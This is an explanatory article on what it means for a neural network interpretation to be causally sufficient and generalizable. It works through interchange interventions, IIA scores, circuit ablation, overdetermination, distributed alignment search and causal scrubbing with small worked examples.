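# Causal Sufficiency and Generalizability of Neural Network Interpretations

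## What do causal sufficiency and generalizability mean for an interpretation?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers, called vectors, through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from earlier ones, using weights that the network acquired in training. The numbers that a layer produces on a given input are its activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can read and overwrite every weight and activation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, but these facts do not give them an understanding of it, because nobody can reason with page after page of vectors.

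An interpretation consists of a high-level causal model and an alignment. The model has a few variables that a person can name, with rules for computing each one from others and, finally, the output. The alignment maps each variable to the part of the network's activations that supposedly carries it. Most such work is done in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations rather than only its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

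An interpretation has causal sufficiency if its variables account for everything that determines the output, and generalizability if it holds beyond the inputs that the researchers looked at while building it. Lacking either property is an especially important way for an interpretation to be false.

### A network that adds three numbers

The usual teaching example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), and the Stanford AI Lab later expanded on it in a blog post. A small network takes three numbers, x, y and z, passes them through one layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3, and outputs x + y + z. Suppose that it never makes a mistake.

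We can't tell from a network's perfect answers how it computes the sum of x, y and z. It might add x and y first, or y and z, or all three at once. One hypothesis, which serves as the high-level causal model, is that it first computes S1 = x + y, keeps the third number separately as w = z, and then adds S1 and w. The alignment places S1 at L3 and w at L1, and assigns no variable to L2.

To test this, researchers use an intervention, setting a variable or an activation to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run. They begin with the high-level model. On the base input, [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input, [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. They then run the model on the base input again, but replace S1 with its value from the source input. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.

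Then they do the same to the network. They run it on [1, 3, 5] but replace the activation at L3 with the one L3 produced on [4, 5, 6]. This is called an interchange intervention. The test is informative because 14 is not the sum of either input.

If the network outputs 14, that is one piece of evidence that L3 plays the part of S1. It is only one piece. With the digits 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs of base and source, and the claim about L3 requires the network and the model to agree on every pair. (In practice researchers often report the share of swaps that agree, the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.)

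If the network outputs something else, the hypothesis fails on that pair, and the output often suggests why. An output of 9 means that swapping L3 made no difference here. An output of 15 fits a network in which L3 already carries the whole sum. An output of 12 fits one in which L3 carries only x, since 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. These results count against pairing S1 with L3, but they don't rule out S1 altogether. The network may still compute x + y in another neuron or spread it over several, which is why the method of Geiger and colleagues includes a search over many alignments.

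A network can contain information that it never uses. A probe, a small model trained to recover a piece of information from a layer, can therefore show that x + y is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The 2021 paper constructs a simple network in which a probe succeeds on a part with no causal role. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it tests whether changing a part's activations changes the output.

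### Circuits, ablation and two sets of inputs

Language models have far more parts than the adding network, and many researchers start with places in the model instead of variables. They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they propose is responsible for some behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, work with several standard behaviours. In one, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary".

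To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with zero, an average or a value from another input to remove the information they carry. The circuit is faithful if what remains still favours "Mary" over "John" about as strongly as the full model does. A circuit alone is less than an interpretation because it specifies locations without explaining what each one computes, but we can still ask whether it is sufficient for the model's behaviour.

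Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally advise researchers to take the replacement value from another prompt. Activations on "The Colosseum is in" encode many facts: the text is English, it concerns a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting the chosen part's activations to zero removes whatever it held of this information. Replacing them with activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so the cause of any change in the answer is much clearer.

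Researchers find or fit an interpretation on one set of inputs, the discovery set, and test it on another, the held-out set. For each version of a task, Rai and colleagues use 600 prompts for discovery and hold out 200. Testing on held-out inputs helps rule out accidental fits, which a search through enough circuits or alignments will produce. The test is weaker when both sets come from the same template, because they share that template's peculiarities. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that experiments that swap activations support no claim about a model's behaviour outside the kinds of prompt that the researchers tried.

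### The two requirements come apart

Causal sufficiency holds when the proposed variables determine the network's output, whatever happens in the rest of the network. In the adding network, this means that once L3 and L1 have their values, nothing that happens at L2 can change the answer. In the formal theory of the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues put every low-level variable that has no high-level partner into a separate compartment of the alignment and describe these variables as "forgotten". Sufficiency requires that the forgotten variables make no difference to the output once the proposed variables are set.

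An interpretation of a network is generalizable if it stays accurate for that network on inputs beyond those researchers used to build it. Whether another network performs the same task in the same way is a separate question.

An interpretation can have either property without the other, and small changes to the example are enough to show it.

Suppose first that L3 holds x + y only up to 9, and L2 holds any excess. The final step adds all three neurons, so the network still adds perfectly. A researcher tests the original interpretation, S1 at L3 and w at L1, on a discovery set in which the first two numbers always sum to at most 9, as in [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6]. On every input in the set, L2 is zero, every swap at L3 produces the predicted output, and S1 and w account for the whole output.

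Then the researcher tries [8, 7, 2] as a source. Its S1 is 15, so the high-level model predicts 15 + 5 = 20. The network outputs 14, because L3 contributes only 9 and L2, still running on the base input, adds nothing. The interpretation, which was exact on the discovery set, is therefore false outside it. No held-out set with the same restriction on x and y, however large, would have exposed the fault. Once someone has found the bad input, the repair is easy. Aligning S1 with L2 and L3 together makes the swap give 20.

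This also happens in practice. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds a diagnostic method on the observation that an interpretation can be highly faithful on one region of inputs and poor on another. The example also shows that sufficiency is relative to a set of inputs. S1 and w, in their original places, were sufficient whenever x + y was 9 or less, but not for all inputs.

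The opposite case can arise in the earlier network, where L3 holds x + y whatever its size. Suppose an interpretation has a single variable, S1 at L3, and a single rule, that the output rises by as much as S1 does. Swapping the L3 value from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] raises S1 from 4 to 9 and the output from 9 to 14. With [8, 7, 2] as the source, S1 rises from 4 to 15 and the output from 9 to 20. The rule is right in both swaps and will hold for any choice of three numbers.

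But S1 does not determine the output. When S1 is 9, the network can output anything from 9 to 18, depending on z, which the interpretation leaves out. So although the interpretation generalizes perfectly, it is not sufficient. It may still have value, because a partial account can still be true. But it cannot predict the network's output on a given input, and fixing this requires adding another variable, not collecting more data of any kind.

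### Hidden common causes, and necessity

The term "causal sufficiency" can mislead readers from statistics because it has an older meaning in causal discovery, where researchers try to infer from data which variables cause which. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993), in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, call a set of variables causally sufficient if it includes every common cause of any two or more of its members, apart from causes that never vary in the population. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the basic case where this condition fails, in which an unmeasured variable L drives both Y and Z. An algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency will attribute the dependence between Y and Z to a link between them, when it actually comes from L.

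A set of variables is causally sufficient in the statistical sense if it omits no common cause of its members. An interpretation needs its variables to fix the output, and the adding task shows that these two properties are independent. The task's output is x + y + z, and in this example the three inputs vary independently. The set containing x, z and the output is causally sufficient in the statistical sense, because the missing y affects only the output, but x and z do not fix the output. If we replace x and z with A = x + 2y and B = z − y, their sum is always x + y + z, so they do fix the output. However, this set omits y, which is a cause of both A and B, so it is not causally sufficient in the statistical sense.

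This difference arises because a statistician may be unable to measure a common cause, whereas researchers can observe and manipulate everything in a neural network, as Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Researchers therefore choose what an interpretation leaves out. The sense of causal sufficiency that matters for interpretations is closer to one in the philosophy of causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) distinguishes six formal answers to the question of when setting some variables is enough to bring about an outcome.

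Sufficiency also differs from necessity. In Barez and colleagues' simple definition, a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it eliminates the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate that neither implies the other with two imaginary components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, disrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring only A in a disrupted network does not bring it back, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If the third needs only one of them, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but disrupting only A has no effect because B is still working, so A is sufficient but not necessary.

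Real language models contain arrangements of the second kind. In the task with Mary and John, certain attention heads (components that move information between words) copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, a backup head that previously did little takes over some of the copying. A researcher who tested only for necessity would therefore underestimate how much the original head contributes.

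Components can be sufficient for an output without explaining how the network computes it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring one late neuron brings the answer back, even though the circuit also needs an earlier attention head and the representations of both words, because the neuron's value already contains their effects. In the extreme case, the activations just before the output determine the output in any network, so identifying them explains nothing. Sufficiency is a demanding requirement only when the variables are few and each has a definite meaning.

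Anyone who uses an interpretation to predict or change a model's behavior needs both properties. A missing variable can reverse a prediction on a familiar input, and a failure to generalize can make a prediction wrong on an unfamiliar one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If an edit to the activations changes refusal under tested conditions, that does not establish that the edited part is the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will still work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the refusal.

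## When does a set of variables fully account for an output?

In the adding network, only the final sum came after the three neurons, so it was clear what it meant for two of them to determine the output. Most networks have many layers between a proposed variable and the output. Whether the variable determines the output then depends on what researchers do with the rest of the network while they set the variable's value.

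### Predicting, setting and disturbing

The weakest condition is that the variables predict the output. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, uses a bank's loan decisions to show why prediction is not enough. The bank approves a loan if an applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and customers with more than 1,000,000 in savings rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so having a box predicts approval perfectly, but renting one will not help an applicant who has no savings.

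Beckers defines three stronger conditions, all of which involve setting variables rather than observing them. Let X be the proposed variables, x their values, Y the output and y its value. A context is whatever enters the causal model from outside, which for a neural network is the input.

- X = x is weakly sufficient for Y = y if, in every context, setting X to x and letting everything else run normally gives Y = y.
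- X = x is strongly sufficient for Y = y along a set of variables N, which includes Y, if setting X to x gives each variable in N a single value, with Y = y. This must hold in every context and for any values that we force on the variables outside X and N.
- X = x is directly sufficient for Y = y if setting X to x gives Y = y in every context and for any values that we force on all the other variables.

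Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency. Weak sufficiency implies prediction, because if X already has the value x in some context, setting it to x changes nothing, so Y must already be y.

At the bank, savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for a loan whatever the applicant's income, because five times that amount is 225,005. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are normally enough too, because they produce savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. But if an applicant hears this, decides that savings don't matter and spends 20,000 of them, the total falls to 150,000 and the bank will refuse the loan. Income and deposit are therefore strongly sufficient along a pathway N that contains savings and the loan decision, but not directly sufficient. Beckers proposes that an explanation should name N, so that people know what they must leave alone.

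Weak sufficiency without strong sufficiency is odder. It can happen in a network with two neurons, A and B, between a variable x and the output. A copies some unrelated number from the input, B computes x − A, and the output is A + B. If we set x to 7, the output is 7 on every input, so x = 7 is weakly sufficient. But it isn't strongly sufficient. We can't put A or B in N, because each still varies with the input when x = 7, and if we leave both outside, overwriting B changes the output.

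Direct sufficiency is too strict for variables in the middle of a deep network, because forcing arbitrary values on the last layer will change the output regardless of what came before. Strong sufficiency is a more sensible standard, because it allows us to disturb only what lies outside the pathway from the variables to the output. Even this is demanding, since every neuron on the pathway must respond only to the proposed variables. An interpretation must also meet the standard for every value its variables can take, and its high-level rules must give the correct y each time.

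Beckers proves that all three notions coincide when a causal model contains only input variables and an output, and no input variable causes another. Many methods that explain a prediction by its input features assume these conditions. The conditions don't hold inside a network, where activations in one layer cause those in the next.

### Intervening and translating

An interpretation also says how its variables depend on one another. The condition that Geiger and colleagues use for this is

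τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I)).

Here L is the network, H is the high-level model, and L_I is the network under an intervention I. Solve gives the resulting values of all the variables. The function τ translates activations into values of the high-level variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the high-level model. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the high-level model. If this holds for every intervention that ω can translate, and both translations come from an alignment, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

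The earlier swap in the adding network, which set L3 to 9 on the input [1, 3, 5], meets this condition. After the swap, the network's activations translate into S1 = 9, w = 5 and an output of 14. Setting L3 to 9 translates into setting S1 to 9 in the high-level model, which then gives the same three values.

This is stronger than matching inputs to outputs, which allows only interventions that set the input and compares only the final answers. A rival model could first compute S2 = y + z, with S2 at L3, and then add x. It would give the right sum on all 1,000 inputs, but for the same swap, with [4, 5, 6] as the source, it would predict 1 + 11 = 12 instead of 14.

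The strength of the condition depends on which interventions we include. L2 has no high-level counterpart, so overwriting it corresponds to leaving the high-level model unchanged. If we include interventions on L2, the equation holds only if overwriting L2 does not change S1, w or the output. Without these interventions, we don't test whether L2 could interfere.

An exact abstraction either holds or fails, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between the translated result and the high-level model's result, how often to draw each intervention, and how to combine the distances into one number. In one example, the translation keeps only the last digit of each number, and the high-level model adds the last digits of two numbers. For 7 + 8, the translated sum is 5, but the high-level model gives 15. The two results differ by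 10 for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits and agree for the other 55, so the average distance is 4.5. Counting agreements, as IIA does, gives a score of 55%, and taking the worst case gives a distance of 10.

### A score for concepts, and a trained explainer

Researchers in the wider field of explainable AI have developed their own versions of sufficiency. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) score how completely a set of concepts accounts for a classifier's predictions, where a concept is a direction in the activations of one layer.

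They keep only a list of numbers, v(x), that records how strongly the activations on input x point along each concept's direction, with weak matches set to zero. They then train a small network, g, to rebuild the layer's activations from v(x), and run the rest of the classifier, h, on the result. If f is the full classifier, y the correct label and a the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

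η = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a).

The numerator is the best accuracy any g can achieve from the concepts alone, minus chance accuracy. The denominator is the full classifier's accuracy, minus chance accuracy. A score of 0 means the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they recover all of the classifier's accuracy.

Yeh and colleagues searched for concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8% when chance is 50%. Two of the concepts matched mostly negative passages and two matched mostly positive ones. When the researchers added five passages typical of the most bluntly negative concept to the end of each test review, the network's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Adding five random sentences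 lowered it only to 0.498.

The added passages are causal evidence that the network responds to this kind of text, but the completeness score is closer to a measure of prediction. The rebuilding network has 500 hidden units and may learn to work out the label from the concepts in a way the original classifier does not. The formula also compares answers with the correct labels rather than with the classifier's answers. If the classifier errs on one tenth of the inputs and the rebuilt version errs on a different tenth, the concepts score a perfect 1 even though the two disagree on a fifth of all inputs.

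Yeh and colleagues show why it makes sense to score concepts as a set. Suppose the output is the XOR of several independent fair bits, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. All the bits together score 1. Omitting any one drops the score to 0, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. An account that is missing only one variable can therefore be useless for prediction.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Causality Inspired Framework for Model Interpretation*, make sufficiency a goal of training. They show that the scores of some well-known explanation methods correspond to an average treatment effect, the average change in an outcome from changing a cause. A cause can have a large average effect and still leave much of a particular prediction unexplained. They therefore want explanations that are complete and that identify causes common to many inputs instead of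 coincidences in one.

Wu and colleagues' explainer, CIMI, has three modules. The causal sufficiency and causal intervention modules together make the explanations sufficient and generalizable, and the causal prior module makes learning easier. Sufficiency and generalizability require different losses (a loss is a number that training tries to reduce). A loss for sufficiency should be high when the chosen causes fail to reproduce the model's prediction, while a loss for generalizability should be high when the explanation changes along with parts of the input that don't matter. In their experiments, CIMI produced better and more generalizable explanations, which also helped with debugging and improving models. Low training losses don't prove either property, because the explainer is trained on only some of the possible inputs.

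### Which output?

The completeness score counts only the classifier's top answer. Other researchers measure the difference between the model's scores for two answers, or compare the whole distribution of probabilities over answers. The same variables may be sufficient by one of these measures and not by another.

Return to the sentence about Mary and John, and suppose that an interpretation has a single variable, the name that should come next. Its value is "Mary" on four different prompts, on which the model gives these probabilities:

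| Prompt | "Mary" | "John" | "them" | Top answer | "Mary" score minus "John" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Mary | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Mary | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Mary | 2.08 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | them | 0.69 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first two probabilities, which equals the difference between the corresponding scores before the model turns them into probabilities.

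On prompts 1 and 3 alone, the variable fixes the top answer but not the difference, and therefore not the distribution. On prompts 1 and 2 alone, it fixes both the top answer and the difference, but "them" is still more than twice as likely on prompt 2. On prompts 1 and 4 alone, it fixes the difference but not the top answer. Only an account of the whole distribution covers all these measures, and an account that is full for one measure may omit whatever makes the model say "them".

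The choice of output also affects which components researchers find. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) re-examined a published circuit in Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with 4. The circuit included a middle-layer feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit showed how the model computed that feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the output instead of the model's answer. The new search found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

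The first search had missed these steps because a cause of a cause need not have a noticeable effect on the final outcome. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck. Ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Someone who only wants to know which components to edit may not need the intermediate steps, which matter more for predicting what the model will do with an unfamiliar list.

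### Sufficiency for free

Beckers's conditions all allow trivial answers, such as the output itself or the activations just before it. These meet direct sufficiency especially easily, because there is so little after them to disturb. The complete input is weakly sufficient for the output, and strongly sufficient if we treat everything between the two as the protected pathway.

The abstraction condition has its own trivial case. A high-level model faithfully describes any deterministic network if its only variables are the input and output and a table lists the network's output for every input. For the adding network, this table has 1,000 rows, but it doesn't show how the network adds.

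Requiring fewer variables doesn't exclude a copy of the output, since the copy is only one variable. An interpretation needs an informative rule for how the network computes each variable from others, but the copy's rule would have to describe the entire computation we wanted to explain. S1 is better because its rule, x + y, is much simpler than the task and we can test it separately from the final addition.

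### When two causes are each enough

The problem is harder when an output has more causes than it needs, which philosophers call overdetermination. In their usual example, two children throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if one child had not thrown, and by the simplest counterfactual test neither rock caused it to break.

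A network can have two neurons, R1 and R2, and an output that is 1 if either neuron is 1 (an OR gate). When both are 1, setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, as with Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary components, so a researcher who ablates one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0, which shows that the pair matters. Restoring either neuron then brings the output back to 1, which shows that each is enough on its own.

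Mueller points out that the problem remains when outputs are continuous. Suppose the two neurons each add 8 to a total that starts at −4, and the network passes this total through a logistic curve, which flattens near 0 and 1. The output is 0.018 with neither neuron active, 0.982 with one, and above 0.9999 with both. Removing one neuron therefore lowers the output by less than 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.98. Researchers commonly discard components whose effect falls below some threshold, and here they would discard both neurons.

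Testing every combination is impossible in practice. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and far more sets of three or more. Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time, and interventions that switch inactive components on as well as active ones off. In the OR gate, if both neurons start at 0, setting R1 to 1 changes the output without a joint intervention. Varied inputs also help tell components apart. If one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political ones, and both promote the names of countries, they may look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but prompts that contain only one kind of term will separate them.

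It is uncertain how often this matters in language models. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model in which several active components were simultaneously redundant in this way. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. The documented cases were of preemption, in which one component produces the effect and another takes over only if the first fails, as the backup heads do. Preemption is easier to discover because researchers can ablate the components they already know about and see which ones become important next.

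Joint interventions can also make a variable look responsible for an output when it played no part in producing it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her sex would not get her the loan, because she would then fail the credit check, and changing only her credit would not help either, because the bank would still reject her without checking it. Only changing both gets her the loan, which makes her sex and her credit look equally responsible, although the bank never looked at her credit.

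Urbaniak and colleagues solve this by holding part of what really happened fixed, an idea they take from the theory of actual causality. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we keep that fact and change only her sex, she gets the loan. In a network, this means changing one component while holding another's activation at its original value, which can reveal the route the computation took on a particular input. The number of possible combinations is again a problem, this time combinations of things to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore test only a sample, which risks missing a rare combination that would have revealed a cause.

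### Why ask for necessity and minimality too?

Anyone can make an account sufficient by adding variables until it includes the whole network. Minimality rules out such padding by requiring that no smaller part of the account be sufficient. For Beckers, a good explanation is minimal in both its variables and its protected pathway, so it cites no unnecessary causes and relies on no more of the system behaving normally than it must.

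Testing for necessity helps us avoid crediting a variable with an output that would have occurred without it. In another of Beckers's examples, a fire starts in an office, the sprinklers come on and the building survives. As long as the sprinklers work, the fire is sufficient for the building not to burn down, because it sets them off. But starting a fire is a bad way to protect a building, since having no fire would also have been sufficient, without relying on sprinklers. We notice this only when we ask what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different. *SUNY (2024)*, a framework for explaining image classifiers, tests both whether preserving the proposed causes maintains the output and whether changing them alters it.

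The OR gate shows that researchers have to apply these requirements over a range of inputs. When R1 and R2 are both 1, either neuron alone is a minimal sufficient set, so neither is necessary, and choosing one leaves out a real cause. But across all four combinations of values, neither neuron alone determines the output, because the output depends on R2 when R1 is 0 and on R1 when R2 is 0. The smallest set that is sufficient on every input therefore contains both neurons, and each is necessary on some inputs. An interpretation of the gate must include both, even though one neuron can be enough to explain a single output.

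## How do swapped activations test sufficiency?

A high-level model is an abstraction of a network only if the two agree under every intervention that the alignment can translate. Researchers can't try every such intervention, and for most activations they don't know the translation τ. Interchange interventions help with both problems. To set S1 to 9 in the adding network, a researcher can run the network on an input whose first two numbers add up to 9 and copy L3's activation, without knowing how L3 encodes a 9.

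### From single swaps to a score

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA for one high-level variable V, which the alignment pairs with a group of activations A. A swap succeeds if the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts, and IIA is the share of successes over all pairs of a base input b and a source input s:

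IIA = (1 / |X|²) Σ_{b, s ∈ X} 1[H_{V←V(s)}(b) = κ(L_{A←A(s)}(b))]

X is the set of inputs and |X| is its size. H and L are again the high-level model and the network. V(s) and A(s) are the values that V and A take on the source input s, and the arrows mark what the researcher overwrites. The function κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, usually by taking the most probable one. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In practice, researchers usually test a random sample of pairs.

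If IIA is 1 over all pairs, then a version of H reduced to its input, its output and V is an abstraction of L. The score doesn't cover any other variable in H.

### Right on four inputs, wrong on six swaps

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the score with a network that should answer True only when both of its inputs, p and q, are True. With True as 1 and False as 0, it has two neurons:

N1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

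N2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs True if N1 + N2 is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are True, at most 0.55 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so the network is correct on all four input combinations.

The high-level model has two variables, V1 = p and V2 = q, and outputs True if both are True. The alignment pairs V1 with N1 and V2 with N2. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so testing both variables takes 32 swaps.

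We swap V1, with p = False, q = True as the base and p = True, q = False as the source. In the high-level model, V1 is now True and V2 was already True, so the prediction is True. In the network, N1 takes the value 0.45 from the source and N2 keeps 0.5 from the base. The total is 0.95, and the network outputs False.

Six of the 32 swaps fail, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. They fail because each neuron also responds slightly to the other neuron's input. When both inputs are True, the total exceeds 1 only if it includes both of these extra contributions of 0.05. A swap between two different inputs that should produce True always removes at least one of them, so the total drops to 1 or 0.95. Ordinary accuracy can't reveal this, however many inputs we check, because both neurons respond to the same p and q on an ordinary run. Both contributions are therefore present whenever p and q are True,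 and no input produces N1 = 0.45 and N2 = 0.5 together.

The score of 81.25% also overstates how well the network does. In eight of the 32 swaps, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the network can't fail. Of the other 24, the high-level model predicts False for 18, and the network gets all 18 right and the remaining six wrong. A network that answered False after every swap would do equally well on these 24.

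The researchers then used the failed swap above as a training example. One update raised the two larger weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly adjusted the threshold and output weights. All 32 swaps then succeeded, and the network still gave the right answer on all four ordinary inputs. The leaks of 0.05 remained but no longer affected any answer. IIA can therefore be 100% despite some contamination between variables, as long as κ hides it.

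### Finding a variable that is spread over many neurons

A swap may fail only because the researcher looked for the variable in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same task and a different two-neuron network. This network rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees to get its two activations, and answers True if they add up to more than 1.8.

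On the base input (0, 1) the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and on the source input (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False where the high-level model predicts True. But if we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q. Swapping the first coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add to 1.88, and the network outputs True. The high-level model was right about this network, but each of its variables lies along a direction that combines both neurons.

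In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of the 2023 paper, learns one:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions each high-level variable gets.
2. Run the network on the base and source inputs, and multiply each set of activations by a rotation matrix R. Each new coordinate is a mixture of neurons.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's, and leave the other coordinates alone.
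4. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to ordinary activations, and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to make the two agree more often.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula. If h(b) and h(s) are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the network continues from

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s)),

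where P₁ keeps only the variable's coordinates and P₀ keeps only the rest. Training changes nothing except R. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so DAS searches for an alignment without teaching the network the task. For one layer of 768 neurons, Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every group of 32 neurons would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. DAS took 1,105.

The main experiment used a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. The researchers trained a small three-layer network until it made no errors on its training data or on unseen inputs. They then compared three high-level models that solve the task. The first has a variable for each pair that records whether its objects match,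 the second has this variable only for the first pair, and the third stores only the first object and computes everything else in the last step.

| High-level variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Search over groups of neurons, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
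| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The DAS columns show the best IIA across several sizes of network and subspace. Guessing would score about 0.5, because the two answers are equally common. The network's first layer therefore contains the two match variables in a form that swaps can control. The identity of the first object scores no better than guessing. An analyst who had tried only groups of neurons would have scored 0.60 and probably abandoned the correct account. The match variables are gone by the third layer, as expected if the network has already combined them.

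These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs that DAS trained on. Simple memorisation is unlikely, since the rotation in the smaller network has 256 entries and there were 640,000 training examples. A large rotation has more freedom, and DAS can raise IIA even on very wide networks with random weights.

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" stored the objects themselves. They trained a second rotation inside it to find the identity of the first object, but it scored 0.50 or 0.51. The network had discarded the objects and kept only the relation between them.

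The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car", the answer depends on whether "taxi" implies "car", and a negation reverses the answer. DAS found variables for the word relation and the negation with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation could split the subspace for the relation into parts that held the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the first test would succeed whether this layer had computed the relation or only stored the words that later layers needed to compute it.

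### Resampling everything at once

In an interchange intervention, researchers usually change a variable and predict a new output. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, instead makes as many replacements as possible that should leave the network's behaviour the same.

If an interpretation is correct, two kinds of replacement leave the network's output unchanged. An activation that carries a variable can take its value from any other input on which the variable is the same, and an activation that plays no part in the interpretation can take its value from any input at all. Suppose the interpretation of the adding network places S1 at L3, w at L1 and nothing at L2, and the reference input is [1, 3, 5]. L3 can take its value from [2, 2, 8], because 2 + 2 is also 4. L1 can take its value from [9, 0, 5], which has the same third number, and L2 can take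 its value from any input, such as [7, 7, 7]. If the interpretation is right, the output is still 9.

In the faulty version of the network, L2 holds any amount by which x + y exceeds 9, and the output is 14. The first two numbers in [7, 7, 7] sum to 14, so L2 contributes an extra 5.

In a deeper network, the algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each important part that feeds the output, it draws a random input that agrees with the reference on the variable that the part represents. To compute that part's activation, it repeats the procedure on the parts that feed it, using the newly drawn input as the reference. The unimportant parts that feed the same place all get their activations from one random input. As a result, different routes through the network run on different inputs. One of Redwood's tests combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

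The researchers then measure the scrubbed network's average loss, which rises as its predictions get worse, and put it on a scale:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_original) × 100%

L_original is the loss of the untouched network, and L_baseline is the loss when the mechanism under study gives no useful information. A perfect interpretation scores 100%. Scores can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, because a scrubbed network can do worse than the baseline or better than the original.

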